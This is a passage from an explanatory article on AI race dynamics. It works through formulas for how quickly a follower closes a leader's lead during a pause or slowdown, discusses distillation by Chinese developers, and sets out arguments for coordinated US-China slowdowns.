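If a company with a 93-day lead halts completely, its follower catches up in 93 days. If the leader continues at half speed, catching up takes 186 days. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about 45% of a 93-day lead if all its progress stopped, but only about 15% of a nine-month lead. A two-year pause, which might give researchers time to solve hard safety problems, would last longer than any of these leads.

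Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to the September proposal for this reason. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but questions how much a small lead is worth. A slightly better model doesn't automatically give a country military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy and alliances, among other things. If Bauschard is right, letting a rival catch up for a few months may be less dangerous than building a system nobody can control.

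### When the followers copy the leader

The formula also assumes that followers would keep their speed if the leader slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the better question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Some Chinese progress comes from China's own computing, talent and data, but some comes from American sources, including smuggled chips and *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). A follower that depends on distillation has less to learn from when the stronger model stops improving.

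Let *h* be the part of the follower's speed that comes from its own work, and suppose the rest rises and falls with the leader's speed. The follower then moves at *h* + (1 − *h*) × *s*. Subtracting the leader's speed, *s*, leaves *h* × (1 − *s*), so the follower catches up after

*L* / (*h* × (1 − *s*)).

If half of the follower's speed is independent of the leader's, the leader can halt completely for 186 days instead of 93 before the follower catches up, or run at half speed for 372 days. The true value of *h* is unknown. Followers could also keep learning for a while from models the leader has already released, which would shorten these times.

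Blocking the copying would help even more. With *h* at one half and no copying, the follower moves at half the leader's normal speed, so a leader that also slowed to half speed would keep its lead indefinitely. So tilmanr and Schaeffer have good reason to give distillation special attention, and 祁 reports that American companies are already trying to restrict it. Restrictions may also push Chinese developers to invent more of their own methods, which would make them harder to slow down later.

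The copying argument supports a joint slowdown much better than a pause at one company. If only Anthropic pauses, followers can still learn from OpenAI and Google. Campaigners who want a long pause therefore need the American firms to slow down together, which probably requires government support.

They would gain most from an agreement between the United States and China. If both countries slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead, however short. Condon reports that Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep the technology safe. Amodei praises the White House for arranging a hotline with China for reporting incidents. But neither step limits how fast anyone may train a model, and Trump said after meeting Xi that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".
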